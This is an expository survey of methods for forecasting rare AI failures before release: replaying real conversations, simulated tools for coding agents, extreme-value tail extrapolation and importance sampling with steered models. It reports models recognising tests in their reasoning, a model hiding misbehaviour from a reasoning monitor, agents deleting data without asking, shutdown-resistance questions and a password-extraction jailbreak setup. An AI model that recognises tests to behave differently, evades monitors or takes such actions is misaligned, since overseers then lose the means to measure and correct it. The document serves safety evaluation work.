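OpenAI had published an early form of the method in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), under the name "Evaluations with Representative Prompts". By the time it published the *GPT-5.6 System Card* in July 2026, the company had changed how it made its forecasts. It replayed the same GPT-5.5 conversations with both GPT-5.5 and the new GPT-5.6 Sol, and compared the two simulated rates. If the environment distorts both rates by the same factor, the distortion cancels out. This would not have helped with a behaviour that the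 environment suppressed in only one model.

The environment seems to have improved. When OpenAI compared GPT-5.5's simulated and real rates, the median error was 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, though chance could not explain several of the errors for misaligned behaviour. The comparison between models predicted that forbidden sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. OpenAI judged that this rate was still low enough for release, and it saw no calculator hacking.

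The improvements changed the simulation so much that OpenAI could not fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5. Freezing the graders helps little if the rest of the method changes between the forecast and the check.

### Whether the model can tell

OpenAI reports that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. Replayed conversations should look less like tests, because real users wrote the messages.

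Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2. They showed a fresh copy of the model its real conversations, its replies in a simulation and its work on a range of standard tests, and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copy classified 5.4% of the real conversations as tests, 5.1% of the simulated ones, and between 98.9% and 100% of the work in each group of standard tests. It seemed to rely on obvious clues such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

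A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested unless prompted. The team therefore also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that its alignment was being tested. Such statements appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones, but in 26.8% of tests for scheming, in which a model has an opportunity to deceive or sabotage. Broader reasoning about how the model might be graded or monitored appeared in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.08% of simulated ones and 62% of the scheming tests.

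In this experiment, GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations. An unreleased model continues conversations in which an older model wrote the earlier replies, and a perceptive model might detect that their style differs from its own.

### Simulated tools for coding agents

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots. A coding agent may use its tools hundreds of times in one task, and each result depends on files, servers and websites that have since changed. Recreating their earlier state is often impossible. Giving an unreleased agent access to the live systems would be dangerous, because during the test it could cause the damage that the developer is trying to predict.

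Williams and colleagues had another language model stand in for the tools. When the agent runs a command, this simulator makes up a plausible result. They gave it four kinds of help:

- a record of what happened in the original task, so that the same command can produce the same result
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it can run commands for real
- a searchable collection of past commands and their results
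- access to network services that lets it read but not change anything

They tried this with GPT-5.5 as the new model, on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent, when it ran on GPT-5.4. To measure realism, they showed a judge (a version of GPT-5.4) two endings to the same task, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. A judge that could not tell them apart would pick the simulated one half the time. The judge picked it in 11.6% of cases when the simulator had no help, and in 49.5% when the simulator had all four kinds of help.

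A score near 50% means only that this judge could not tell the difference. When OpenAI simulated later models, the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, picked the simulated ending in about 42% of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra. The record of the original task is least useful when the new agent does something its predecessor did not, which is when a new kind of failure is most likely.

There is some evidence that the agent forecasts are useful. A simulation of GPT-5.4 produced roughly the failure rates that OpenAI had seen in its staff's real use of the model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulation predicted that severe misaligned actions would be more common than with GPT-5.5. These are actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. OpenAI found increases of similar size when it monitored its staff's use of GPT-5.6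 Sol.

In September 2026 OpenAI reported a similar exercise for Astra, using 54,218 tasks from its staff's past use of Codex. Its monitor flagged severe misaligned actions in 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, cites this as part of the evidence that Astra is better aligned. The counts are small, so if the flags are independent, Sol's true rate of flags could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 3.2 times Astra's, though chance alone is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

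A more serious doubt is that the monitor may miss a larger share of Astra's failures than of Sol's. It detects misalignment from a model's written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal misbehaviour there. If the monitor were half as likely to catch a failure by Astra as one by Sol, the two models would have almost the same failure rate. OpenAI's tests suggest that highly destructive actions, such as deleting data, are usually obvious without the reasoning, so this matters more for subtle failures.

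Astra's reasoning also showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. The rate was 0.76% in the original tasks, which several models had carried out. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, as GPT-5.2's results on the standard tests suggest.

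### Public conversations for outside auditors

Only the developer has access to recent private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested whether outsiders could instead use WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Its creators gave people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to publish their conversations. The team had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

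The forecasts had an average error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when the team used recent private conversations. The forecasts were right 64% of the time about which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure, which is better than chance but a weak basis for choosing between models.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. For misaligned behaviour, hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference small enough to be chance. WildChat consists of old ChatGPT conversations, so it may predict failures in OpenAI's models better than in other companies'. It also contains nothing like the work of a modern coding agent.

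### Failures too rare to simulate

OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a simulation of 200,000 replies would contain only one failure on average and could easily contain none. Even a few failures give only a rough estimate. Two failures in 200,000 replies are compatible with any rate from about one in 830,000 to one in 28,000.

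Finding a new kind of failure takes more data than measuring a familiar one. When the team audited the 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations after release, it found nothing new. For a single failure and a perfect grader, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the failure's rate at about one in 233,000. The team claimed only that no new kind of misaligned behaviour was more common than about one in 35,000, because it allowed for as many as ten new kinds and assumed that the audit might overlook any that appeared fewer than ten times. It also assumed that the audit would catch everything that appeared ten times or more. The discovery of calculator hacking supports that assumption but doesn't prove it.

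More replies would lower these limits but require more computing. The team also suggests oversampling conversations that are likely to cause trouble and correcting for this in the estimate. Neither approach would reveal a failure that depends on an affordance the old model lacked if nothing in the old conversations gives the new model a reason to use it.

OpenAI therefore continues to use adversarial tests for rare and severe failures. It gives the example of a failure that happens once in ten million conversations, which has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

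## Forecasting the worst queries from a small test set

Even a simulation of 200,000 replies can measure a failure only if the failure happens during it. Jones and colleagues developed a method that can work when no test reply is harmful. They estimate how close the model comes to failing on each query in a small test set. They then use the queries where it comes closest to forecast how dangerous the worst query will be among the many more that arrive after release.

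The method relies on elicitation probabilities, which contain more information than a count of failures. A model that answers a query safely might have had a one-in-50 chance of failing or a one-in-a-billion chance, and a single reply doesn't show which. Suppose the worst query in a test of 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.03%, and the worst in a test of 1,000 has 2%. Both tests will probably show no failures. But the highest probability rises quickly as the tests grow, and testers can use that trend to try to forecast how high it will be among 100,000 queries.

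### Fitting and extending the line

The forecast takes five steps, with natural logarithms throughout.

1. Draw m queries at random from the population the model will face, and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). The score rises with p. It is about −2.1 when p is 0.03%, 0 when p is 37% and 2.25 when p is 90%.
3. Rank the scores and assign the i-th highest a frequency of i/(m + 1), so that the highest of 1,000 counts as a one-in-1,001 event.
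4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ. Higher scores are rarer, so a is negative.
5. Extend the line to a frequency of one in n, where n is the number of queries expected after release.

Write Q(n) for the score that one query in n exceeds. At that score S is 1/n, so the line gives log(1/n) = aQ(n) + b. Since log(1/n) is −log n,

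Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a,

and the forecast elicitation probability is e^(−e^(−Q(n))).

Jones and colleagues print log n − b instead of log n + b in their equation, which appears to be a sign error. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the formula with the plus sign.

Suppose the worst query in 100 has p = e⁻⁸ (0.03%) and the worst in 1,000 has p = e⁻⁴ (1.8%). The tenfold increase in queries halves −log p, from 8 to 4. If the straight line continues, −log p halves again with each further tenfold increase, so the forecast is e⁻² (14%) for 10,000 queries and e⁻¹ (37%) for 100,000. In the formula, a is about −3.32 and b about −11.5. The printed version of the equation would give 99.9% for 100,000 queries.

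### Why the line might be straight

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many observations. Researchers use it to estimate the chance of events worse than any on record, such as the climate disasters in *Predicting hazards of climate extremes* (2025). According to its central theorem, if the suitably rescaled maximum of independent draws settles into a stable distribution as the number of draws grows, that distribution can take only three shapes. Distributions with very heavy tails lead to one shape, and many with a fixed upper limit lead to another. The third, the Gumbel distribution, arises from many distributions in between, including the bell curve.

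A Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β exceeds x with probability

1 − e^(−ε), where ε = e^(−(x − μ)/β).

Far out in the tail, ε is tiny, so 1 − e^(−ε) is almost equal to ε. The logarithm of the probability is therefore about −x/β + μ/β, which is a straight line in x.

The theorem doesn't show that elicitation scores lead to the Gumbel shape, but Jones and colleagues suggest that they might, by analogy with how language models improve in training. The logarithm of a model's average error falls roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the computing power used to train it. That error is an average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct text. Looking for the worst of n queries is also a kind of optimisation, so log(−log p) for the worst query might fall in a straight line against log n.

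That is a reason to try a straight line, but only experiments can show how far it holds. Even a bell curve, which does lead to the Gumbel shape, has a tail that bends on this kind of plot and looks straight only over a short stretch.

### Three forecasts from one line

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities. The first is the worst-query risk, which is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. Its forecast is Q(n), the level that one in n queries exceeds on average. Even if the line were exactly right, the actual highest probability would exceed this forecast about 63% of the time, because that is the chance that at least one of n queries exceeds Q(n).

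The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold. Testers find it by reading the line in reverse, from the threshold to the frequency. In the worked example, about one query in 340,000 would trigger the failure more than half the time. This forecast suits failures that matter mainly when a query triggers them reliably.

The third quantity is the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure among the n queries. To estimate it, the team simulates a release by drawing a random percentile for each future query. Percentiles within the range of the test get a measured elicitation probability, and more extreme percentiles get one extrapolated from the line. If the line in the example held for all queries, 10,000 queries would have about a 60% chance of producing at least one failure, although the worst single query would have only a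 14% chance.

### Dangerous instructions and misaligned choices

The first experiments covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries designed to draw out instructions. The team measured elicitation probabilities for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

Estimating that many elicitation probabilities by sampling would have taken a lot of computation, so most of the experiments used a stand-in. For each substance, the team wrote one sentence containing a key fact and calculated the probability that the model would reply with exactly that sentence, which can be done in a single pass using the model's token probabilities. For behaviour frequency, the stand-in was the probability of the sentence's most informative word, given the words before it. The team then divided the queries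 at random into small test sets and larger sets that represented the queries a model would receive after release.

The second set of experiments tested for misaligned choices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives a model) for assistants in 21 fields such as sales and medicine. Under each prompt, the model answered 107 multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. One question was whether it would resist a temporary shutdown for updates. Each question had one misaligned answer, and the elicitation probability was the probability that the model would choose it.

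For comparison, the team made forecasts with a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives the average error as a factor, so 10 means a typical forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Straight line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst query, fixed harmful sentence | 47 | 235 |
| Share of queries above a threshold, key word | 6 | 4,500 |
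| Aggregate risk, fixed harmful sentence | 19 | 330 |
| Worst system prompt, misaligned answer | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Share of system prompts that usually lead to a misaligned answer | 11 | 12,500 |

The log-normal method does badly because ordinary queries mostly determine the shape of its bell curve. A modest error in estimating how dangerous the rarest queries are causes an enormous error in estimating how often queries cross a threshold.

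For the worst harmful query, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude with the line and 2.4 with the log-normal method. The line came within a factor of ten in 72% of cases, so, given its average error, the remaining forecasts were wrong by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Results were better with larger test sets. Jones and colleagues report that 86% of forecasts came within a factor of ten when they went from 900 queries to 90,000.

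Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The line's forecast for the worst harmful query was too low in 34% of cases, and the log-normal forecast was too low in 72%. Even a perfect line would be too low about 63% of the time, so the fitted line must tend to overestimate.

Much of the line's error comes from chance in which queries are sampled, since the line depends on only ten of them. When the team averaged its forecasts of behaviour frequency over many random test sets, the typical error fell from a factor of 6 to about 2.4, but a developer with only one test set can't do this.

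The results for the worst system prompt look almost perfect, partly because they include questions on which a prompt in the test set had already made the model likely to choose the misaligned answer. Forecasts are most useful when no test prompt has done this. For those questions, the line's forecasts were off by 14 percentage points on average, and the log-normal method's by 18. When the team combined ten questions into one measure, the two methods were about equally accurate.

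The team also used the forecasts to choose between two models for writing attacks on a fixed budget, a cheap one that could write many attacks and an expensive one that could write fewer but better ones. The forecasts identified the better choice 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that was more often better. When the choice made more than a 100-fold difference, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

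### From stand-ins to real failures

A model can word dangerous instructions in many ways, so the probability of one fixed sentence understates how likely the model is to give them. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku and sampled 100 to 500 replies to each of 10,000 queries. They counted a reply as harmful if it contained the key word anywhere. The highest elicitation probabilities often followed a straight line here too, with some noise.

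These forecasts of the worst query were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. Assuming that the worst query after release would be no worse than the worst in the test was off by a factor of about 3. When no test query had an elicitation probability above 50% but a later one did, the line predicted this three times out of four. That figure doesn't include false alarms. The key word is also only a rough sign of harm, since a reply can mention an ingredient while refusing to explain how to use it.

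Sampling hundreds of replies per query takes a lot of compute, and a behaviour that appears once in 10,000 replies will usually not show up among them. Angell and colleagues estimate such probabilities with less compute by sampling from a deliberately less safe version of the model and correcting for the change. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) presents another estimator that could supply the inputs for the forecast.

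The team's experiments fall well short of what a developer needs. The models date from 2024. For newer models that reason before they reply, a single pass can't give the probability of a fixed sentence, because that probability depends on the reasoning. Language models wrote all the queries and system prompts, so none came from real users or companies. The simulated releases were at most about 1,000 times larger than the tests, but forecasting from 1,000 queries to a day of ChatGPT traffic means extrapolating by a factor of more than a million.

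Jones and colleagues argue that the longer forecast would need only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But the ten highest scores in a test of 1,000 queries cover frequencies from about one in 100 to one in 1,000, a single order of magnitude. A bend in the line too slight to notice over that range could make a forecast six orders of magnitude further out badly wrong. Updating the line with data from live traffic after release would shorten the extrapolation.

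### New wordings of old questions

Angell and colleagues tested a simpler forecast, using 309 harmful questions that the model Grok-3 had reworded 25 times each. They divided the resulting 7,725 queries at random, with 30% for testing and 70% standing in for queries after release. If F(τ) is the share of test queries whose elicitation probability is at most τ, the forecast probability that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

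1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

For example, if one test query in 1,000 is above the threshold, the chance that 1,000 new queries include another is about 63%. The forecasts matched the results on the held-back queries well at several thresholds.

In these data, rewording a question can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million, but one of the rewordings raised it to 19%, so a tester who used only the original question would have missed almost all of the danger.

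However, the forecast was easier than the phrase "unseen queries" suggests. If the team split the queries one by one, as its description implies, nearly every question had wordings in both the test set and the new set. The result therefore shows that measured probabilities carry over to new wordings of familiar questions, but provides little evidence about new questions. The formula also assigns zero probability to any query worse than the worst in the test set. This hardly mattered with only 2.3 times as many new queries as test queries, but it would matter for a release a million times larger than the test. A fitted tail, such as the one Jones and colleagues use, is meant to account for these worse queries.

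### When the dangerous queries are missing from the test

A fitted tail can't account for a kind of query that is absent from the test and unlike everything in it. Suppose the line correctly forecasts that the worst of a million ordinary queries will have an elicitation probability of 0.1%, but one query in 100,000 contains a trigger phrase that always makes the model fail. A test of 1,000 queries will probably contain no trigger phrase. In that case, its ten highest scores, the line fitted to them and the forecast will all be the same as if the trigger didn't exist.

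If a share ε of all queries belongs to such a group, the probability that a test of m queries misses the group and a release of n queries includes it is

(1 − ε)ᵐ × [1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ].

If one query in 100,000 triggers the harmful behaviour, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 99% chance of missing the trigger. Over a million queries after release, the model would fail around ten times on that trigger alone.

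The rule of three therefore still applies to kinds of query, even though the method gets more information from each query. A group that makes up one query in 333 has a 5% chance of being absent from a test of 1,000. A larger test helps only once it contains enough queries from the group. If only one or two of the ten highest scores come from the group, the line can vary greatly between test sets. The line describes the group properly only when all ten come from it, which for the trigger phrase would take well over a million test queries.

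Schwarzer and Niekum place this problem within a general account of the forecast's error. Apart from a remainder that is small for some tails but not for others, they show that

forecast score − actual highest score = rank term + curvature term − occupancy term.

The rank term is noise from treating the exact frequencies of the highest scores as known. Its distribution is the same for every model, apart from its scale. With ten scores it is positive on average, which may explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts tended to be too high. The paper's figures imply that if the worked example were exactly true, the average forecast from a test of 1,000 queries would correspond to about 59% instead of 37%. Changing the frequencies assigned to the ranked scores can remove this bias but not the noise.

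The curvature term depends on how the tail bends. The forecast is too high if scores rise more slowly than a straight line as queries become rarer, and too low if they rise faster. The occupancy term comes from a dangerous group that is missing from the test, and it can only make the forecast too low.

There is evidence that real queries cause underestimates. Schwarzer and Niekum used WildChat conversations that the dataset's creators had marked as toxic to measure the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models they tested, which came from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen because its error was large, the forecast was about 60 times too low even though the simulated release was only eight times larger than the test.

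Jones and colleagues had the opposite result, overestimating more often than they underestimated. One likely reason is that all their queries about a given substance came from the same instructions to the same model, whereas real users write many different kinds of prompt, so their accuracy figures may be too optimistic for real traffic. An offensive first word is a narrow measure of failure, though, and the error could be much larger or smaller for other behaviours.

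### Training a model to fail predictably

If common queries contain no information about the rare dangerous ones, a better forecasting formula won't help. Schwarzer and Niekum instead propose fine-tuning the model until the ordinary straight-line forecast is accurate. They prefer this to deliberately provoking rare failures because severe failures could be dangerous even during a test.

At each training step, the researchers randomly divide a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large simulated release. They fit the line to the ten highest test scores and compare its forecasts with the highest scores in the simulated release. They then adjust the model to reduce the squared errors, with a penalty for changing its ordinary behaviour. The division is new each time, so the model can't learn to treat particular inputs as test inputs.

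A model could also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In a trial with a fixed division of the inputs and no protection against this, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the worst failure probability rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore discards any training signal that would raise an input's risk score.

The first of the two main experiments was a password game. Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, had instructions never to reveal a secret password, and each prompt tried to extract it. Most prompts followed ordinary jailbreak templates, but about 0.3% ended in text that an algorithm had optimised to make the model leak the password. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these optimised prompts, while a simulated release of 891 usually contained at least one, so the original model's forecasts were far too low.

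On passwords the model had not seen in training, forecastability training cut the squared error by a factor of about 60. A typical forecast had been off by a factor of more than 50 and was now off by a factor of less than 2. Ordinary safety training on the same prompts, a statistical correction to the forecasts, and the two combined each cut the squared error by a factor of less than 6.

The improvement is of limited use because forecastability training and ordinary safety training both lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude. The password game shows that training can change the shape of the tail, but a developer who could make a failure this rare would have little need to forecast its probability, let alone to within a factor of 2.

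The second experiment used a simulated agent that had to cross a grid to reach a goal. Most layouts had no traps, but about 0.15% had many. The risk score was how far the agent's expected reward fell short of the best possible. Forecastability training cut the squared error by a factor of 14, and training the agent just to earn more reward cut it by a factor of 15. When the researchers added a statistical correction to each, the factors rose to 52 for forecastability training and 26 for reward training. Forecastability training also improved the agent's worst performance more.

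Schwarzer and Niekum also tested a gentler version for developers who want to leave the model almost unchanged. It never lets a risk score rise above its original value. On the toxic WildChat prompts, it cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved forecasts for 33 of 40 sets of prompts kept out of training. In their first attempts on these prompts, both forecastability training and ordinary safety training ruined the models' replies because the penalty for changing ordinary behaviour applied at the wrong point in the output.

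Training against a risk score can also make the score misleading. The password game's score covers only the first token of the reply, so a model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. The researchers checked 8,064 full replies from a version with 4 billion parameters. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them, and the trained model in none.

The largest model the researchers trained had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems. The method also requires risk scores for a set of inputs as large as the simulated release, so it saves effort only if developers then need many forecasts from small tests. The researchers tested the trained models only on the kinds of input used in training. A trigger phrase that nobody has thought of won't be in the training set, so the fine-tuned model could have a perfectly straight tail on every known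 kind of query and still fail whenever the phrase appears.

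## Sampling from an altered model and correcting for it

Even when testers know which queries are dangerous, they need to sample many answers to measure a small elicitation probability. The table gives the full results of the experiment in which Angell and colleagues asked five models 313 harmful questions 10,000 times each, without a jailbreak.

| Model | Questions whose most probable answer was harmful | Questions with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
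|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of answers per question also changed which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to fewer questions than Qwen2.5-7B when there were few answers per question, but to more questions when there were over about 1,000.

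False alarms can inflate figures like these. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of the questions would seem to have a harmful answer even if the model never gave one. The real false-positive rate must have been lower than that, at least for Olmo-3-7B, because a rate of one in 50,000, spread evenly over the questions, would produce its entire 17.9%. Some of Olmo's rise from 0.3% may still be false alarms.

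The experiment used more than three million answers per model but could not measure the rarest failures. By the rule of three, a question that produced no harmful answers in 10,000 samples could have an elicitation probability as high as one in 3,300. Importance sampling can estimate smaller probabilities from far fewer answers.

### How the weights restore the true rate

In importance sampling, testers draw answers from a proposal model, an altered version of the model that fails often. They then give each failure a weight that corrects for the alteration. Write p(x) for the probability that the original model gives answer x to a query, and q(x) for the probability that the proposal model gives it. Let h(x) be 1 if the answer is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The elicitation probability is the sum of p(x)h(x) over all possible answers. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) gives

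Σ p(x)h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x).

The right-hand side is the average value of [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x) when the answers come from the proposal model. Testers can therefore draw k answers from the proposal model and estimate the elicitation probability as

(1/k) × [w(x₁)h(x₁) + w(x₂)h(x₂) + … + w(xₖ)h(xₖ)], where w(x) = p(x)/q(x).

They can calculate each weight because a language model assigns any text a probability equal to the product of its tokens' probabilities.

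Suppose a model can give two harmful answers to a question, A and B, and gives one or the other once in 10,000 attempts. The proposal model gives one of them 40% of the time. The table shows what testers would expect from 1,000 of the proposal model's answers.

| Answer | Original model | Proposal model | Weight | Expected number | Number × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.006% | 30% | 0.0002 | 300 | 0.06 |
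| B | 0.004% | 10% | 0.0004 | 100 | 0.04 |

The last column adds up to 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.0001, which is the true rate of one in 10,000. The typical error of this estimate is about 4%. Direct sampling would need about 5.6 million answers to be as accurate.

### Missed failures, false alarms and long answers

Now suppose the proposal model still gives answer A 30% of the time but gives B only once in a million answers. B's weight rises to 40. A run of 1,000 answers has a 99.9% chance of containing no B, and the estimate is then about 0.00006, or 40% too low. The usual error bars would extend only about 10% either way, so the testers would be confident in the wrong number. In the one run in 1,000 that does contain B, the estimate is about 400 times too high. The method is unbiased, meaning that the average over many runs is exactly right, but nearly every run gives an underestimate.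 If the proposal model can never give B, even the average is too low.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, measured an underestimate of this kind. They had a very small model continue the opening of a story, and used Angell and colleagues' method to estimate how often the continuation was highly toxic. The estimate was within about 3% of the rate in a million direct samples. They then widened the definition of failure in three steps to include milder toxicity, and reused the same samples. The new estimates were too low by 20%, 36% and 58%. Testers who change their definition of failure therefore also need a new proposal model.

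Grading errors distort the estimate more than in an ordinary test. In the example, harmless answers have an average weight of about 1.7, because the original model gives them more often than the proposal model does. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless answer among the 1,000, the estimate rises by 0.0017, which is 17 times the true rate. For a failure with a true rate of one in a billion, the same mistake would produce an estimate of about one in 600.

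The correction is less reliable for long answers because the weight of an answer is the product of the weights of its tokens. Suppose each token's weight is typically about 10% above or below 1, independently of the others. Using a bell-curve approximation to the logarithm of the total weight, 1,000 samples of 400-token answers carry about as much information as 18 equally weighted samples. With 1,000-token answers, they carry less information than a single equally weighted sample, because one or two enormous weights dominate the result. An agent's task can run to many thousands of tokens.

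### Steering a model towards failure

Angell and colleagues make their proposal model by steering, which requires no training. Steering means changing a model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) while it writes. They take the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests, which gives a direction associated with refusing. Partly removing this direction makes the model refuse less often.

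Stronger steering produces more failures, but it also makes the proposal model less like the original, so the weights vary more. Angell and colleagues limit this variation in two ways.

The first method is to mix the two models. The software draws each token from the original model with probability α and from the steered model otherwise. Anything the original model can write then remains possible, and no token can have a weight above 1/α. These limits multiply across an answer, so if α is 0.1, the limit for ten tokens is 10 billion. Choosing between the models once per answer would instead cap the weight of the whole answer at 10.

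The second is to switch back to the original model after a certain number of tokens. Every later token has a weight of exactly 1, so only the opening tokens affect the product of the weights. This suits harmful questions, because the first few words of the answer often determine whether the model refuses.

Testers must also choose the steering strength, the value of α and the point at which to switch. The ideal proposal model would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the original model does. Every weight would then equal the elicitation probability, so one sample would give the exact answer. Nobody can build this model without already knowing the answer, so Angell and colleagues look for the closest available match using the cross-entropy method. They draw answers using many random combinations of settings, weight the failures, and pick the combination that gives the failures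 the highest weighted average log-probability. They choose the settings using a tenth of the questions and apply them to all of the questions, so the proposal model may suit some questions badly.

The estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. For example, 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 direct samples would have a 95% chance of containing no failure. The method also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and for made-up facts, on 20 questions each. The reduction in answers needed was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer.

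There is little evidence that the method works at the very low probabilities where it would be most useful. Angell and colleagues checked it against 10,000 direct samples per question. A single failure in 10,000 samples is compatible with any rate from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800. They left out questions for which the direct samples contained no failure, so the comparison can't show how well the method works on rarer failures. For one question, they estimated Phi-4's elicitation probability at five in a trillion. That estimate might be right, or it might be too low because the steered model produced only harmful wordings that Phi-4 would almost never use and missed more likely ones.

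Liu and colleagues, who were promoting their own method of sampling in stages, got worse results from steering. With 1,024 answers from Llama-3.1-8B per estimate, the average steering estimate was 31% too low for disinformation, 44% too low for hate and harassment, and 129% too high for illegal goods. However, their steered model gave harmful answers less often than the original in the first two categories, so it hardly worked as a proposal model. The test mainly shows how much steering depends on good settings.

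In another of their story-writing tests, steering did make failures common. The original model failed about once in 80,000 attempts, and the steered model failed 45% of the time. Over 40 runs of 14,336 samples each, the standard deviation of the estimates was still slightly higher than it would have been with direct sampling. But direct sampling would have found nothing in 84% of runs, compared with 11% for the steered model. Steering usually gave a rough estimate where direct sampling would have given none, but it occasionally gave one that was far too high.

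### Training a model to fail

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train the proposal model instead of steering it. Their starting point is a formula for the variance of the estimate, relative to the square of the true rate:

(1/k) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r].

Here r is the share of the proposal model's answers that fail, and D measures how much its mix of failures differs from the original model's. If a failing answer makes up a share a of the original model's failures and a share b of the proposal model's, D is the sum of a²/b over all failing answers, minus 1.

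In the example with answers A and B, r is 0.4 and D is 0.12, so the two terms in the brackets are 1.5 and 0.3. When the proposal model gives B only once in a million, the total rises to about 160,000, compared with about 10,000 for direct sampling. Using a bad proposal model can therefore be much worse than sampling directly.

Iterative Unalignment tries to raise r while keeping D small. It repeats four steps 300 times.

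1. The current proposal model, which starts as a copy of the original, writes 128 answers.
2. The method scores them with a surrogate, a measure that rises as the model gets closer to failing. The surrogate gives useful feedback even when none of the answers fails.
3. It adjusts the proposal model's weights (the numbers that the model learned in training) to raise the surrogate, with a penalty for moving away from the original model's token probabilities.
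4. It strengthens the penalty if the importance weights have become too uneven, and relaxes it if they are more even than necessary.

The testers then freeze the proposal model and estimate the failure rate from fresh answers.

A surrogate need not match the failure exactly. For Yang and colleagues' example of an agent that gains extra permissions and then issues a destructive delete command, a surrogate could measure how likely the agent is to issue the command. Training would then also encourage harmless attempts to delete by agents without the permissions, which wastes samples but doesn't bias the estimate. A surrogate that leaves out some ways of failing is more dangerous, because the proposal model may learn to avoid them. The penalty can't restore them, and the importance weights will look normal because the missing failures aren't in the sample.

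Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 events with probabilities down to one in a billion. In most of the tests, the "failure" was a particular token appearing in a short continuation, chosen because they could calculate its true probability another way. To do this, they recorded the probability the model gave to the token at each step of an ordinary run and added these up until the token appeared, so even runs where it never appeared contributed to the total.

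One test used GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with about 120 million parameters, and ten tokens with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million. With continuations of 50 tokens, about 1,100 samples were enough for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the truth. Direct sampling would have needed about 92 million. Even counting the computing needed to train the proposal model, the method used about 950 times less computing than direct sampling. The average reduction stayed above 800-fold for every length and level of accuracy plotted. With only 128 samples, 95% of estimates for tokens rarer than one in 10 million were typically within a factor of about 15 of the truth.

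The method saved less computing on more complicated events. When three given words had to appear in order, the largest saving was 35-fold, and when they could appear in any order it was 11-fold. For a sequence that occurred in 0.26% of continuations, the method used about 60 times as much computing as direct sampling because of the training it required. The larger model, Gemma-2, has 2.6 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The researchers tested it only on continuations of ten tokens, and the method needed about four times as many samples for it as for GPT-2 Small on similarly rare tokens.

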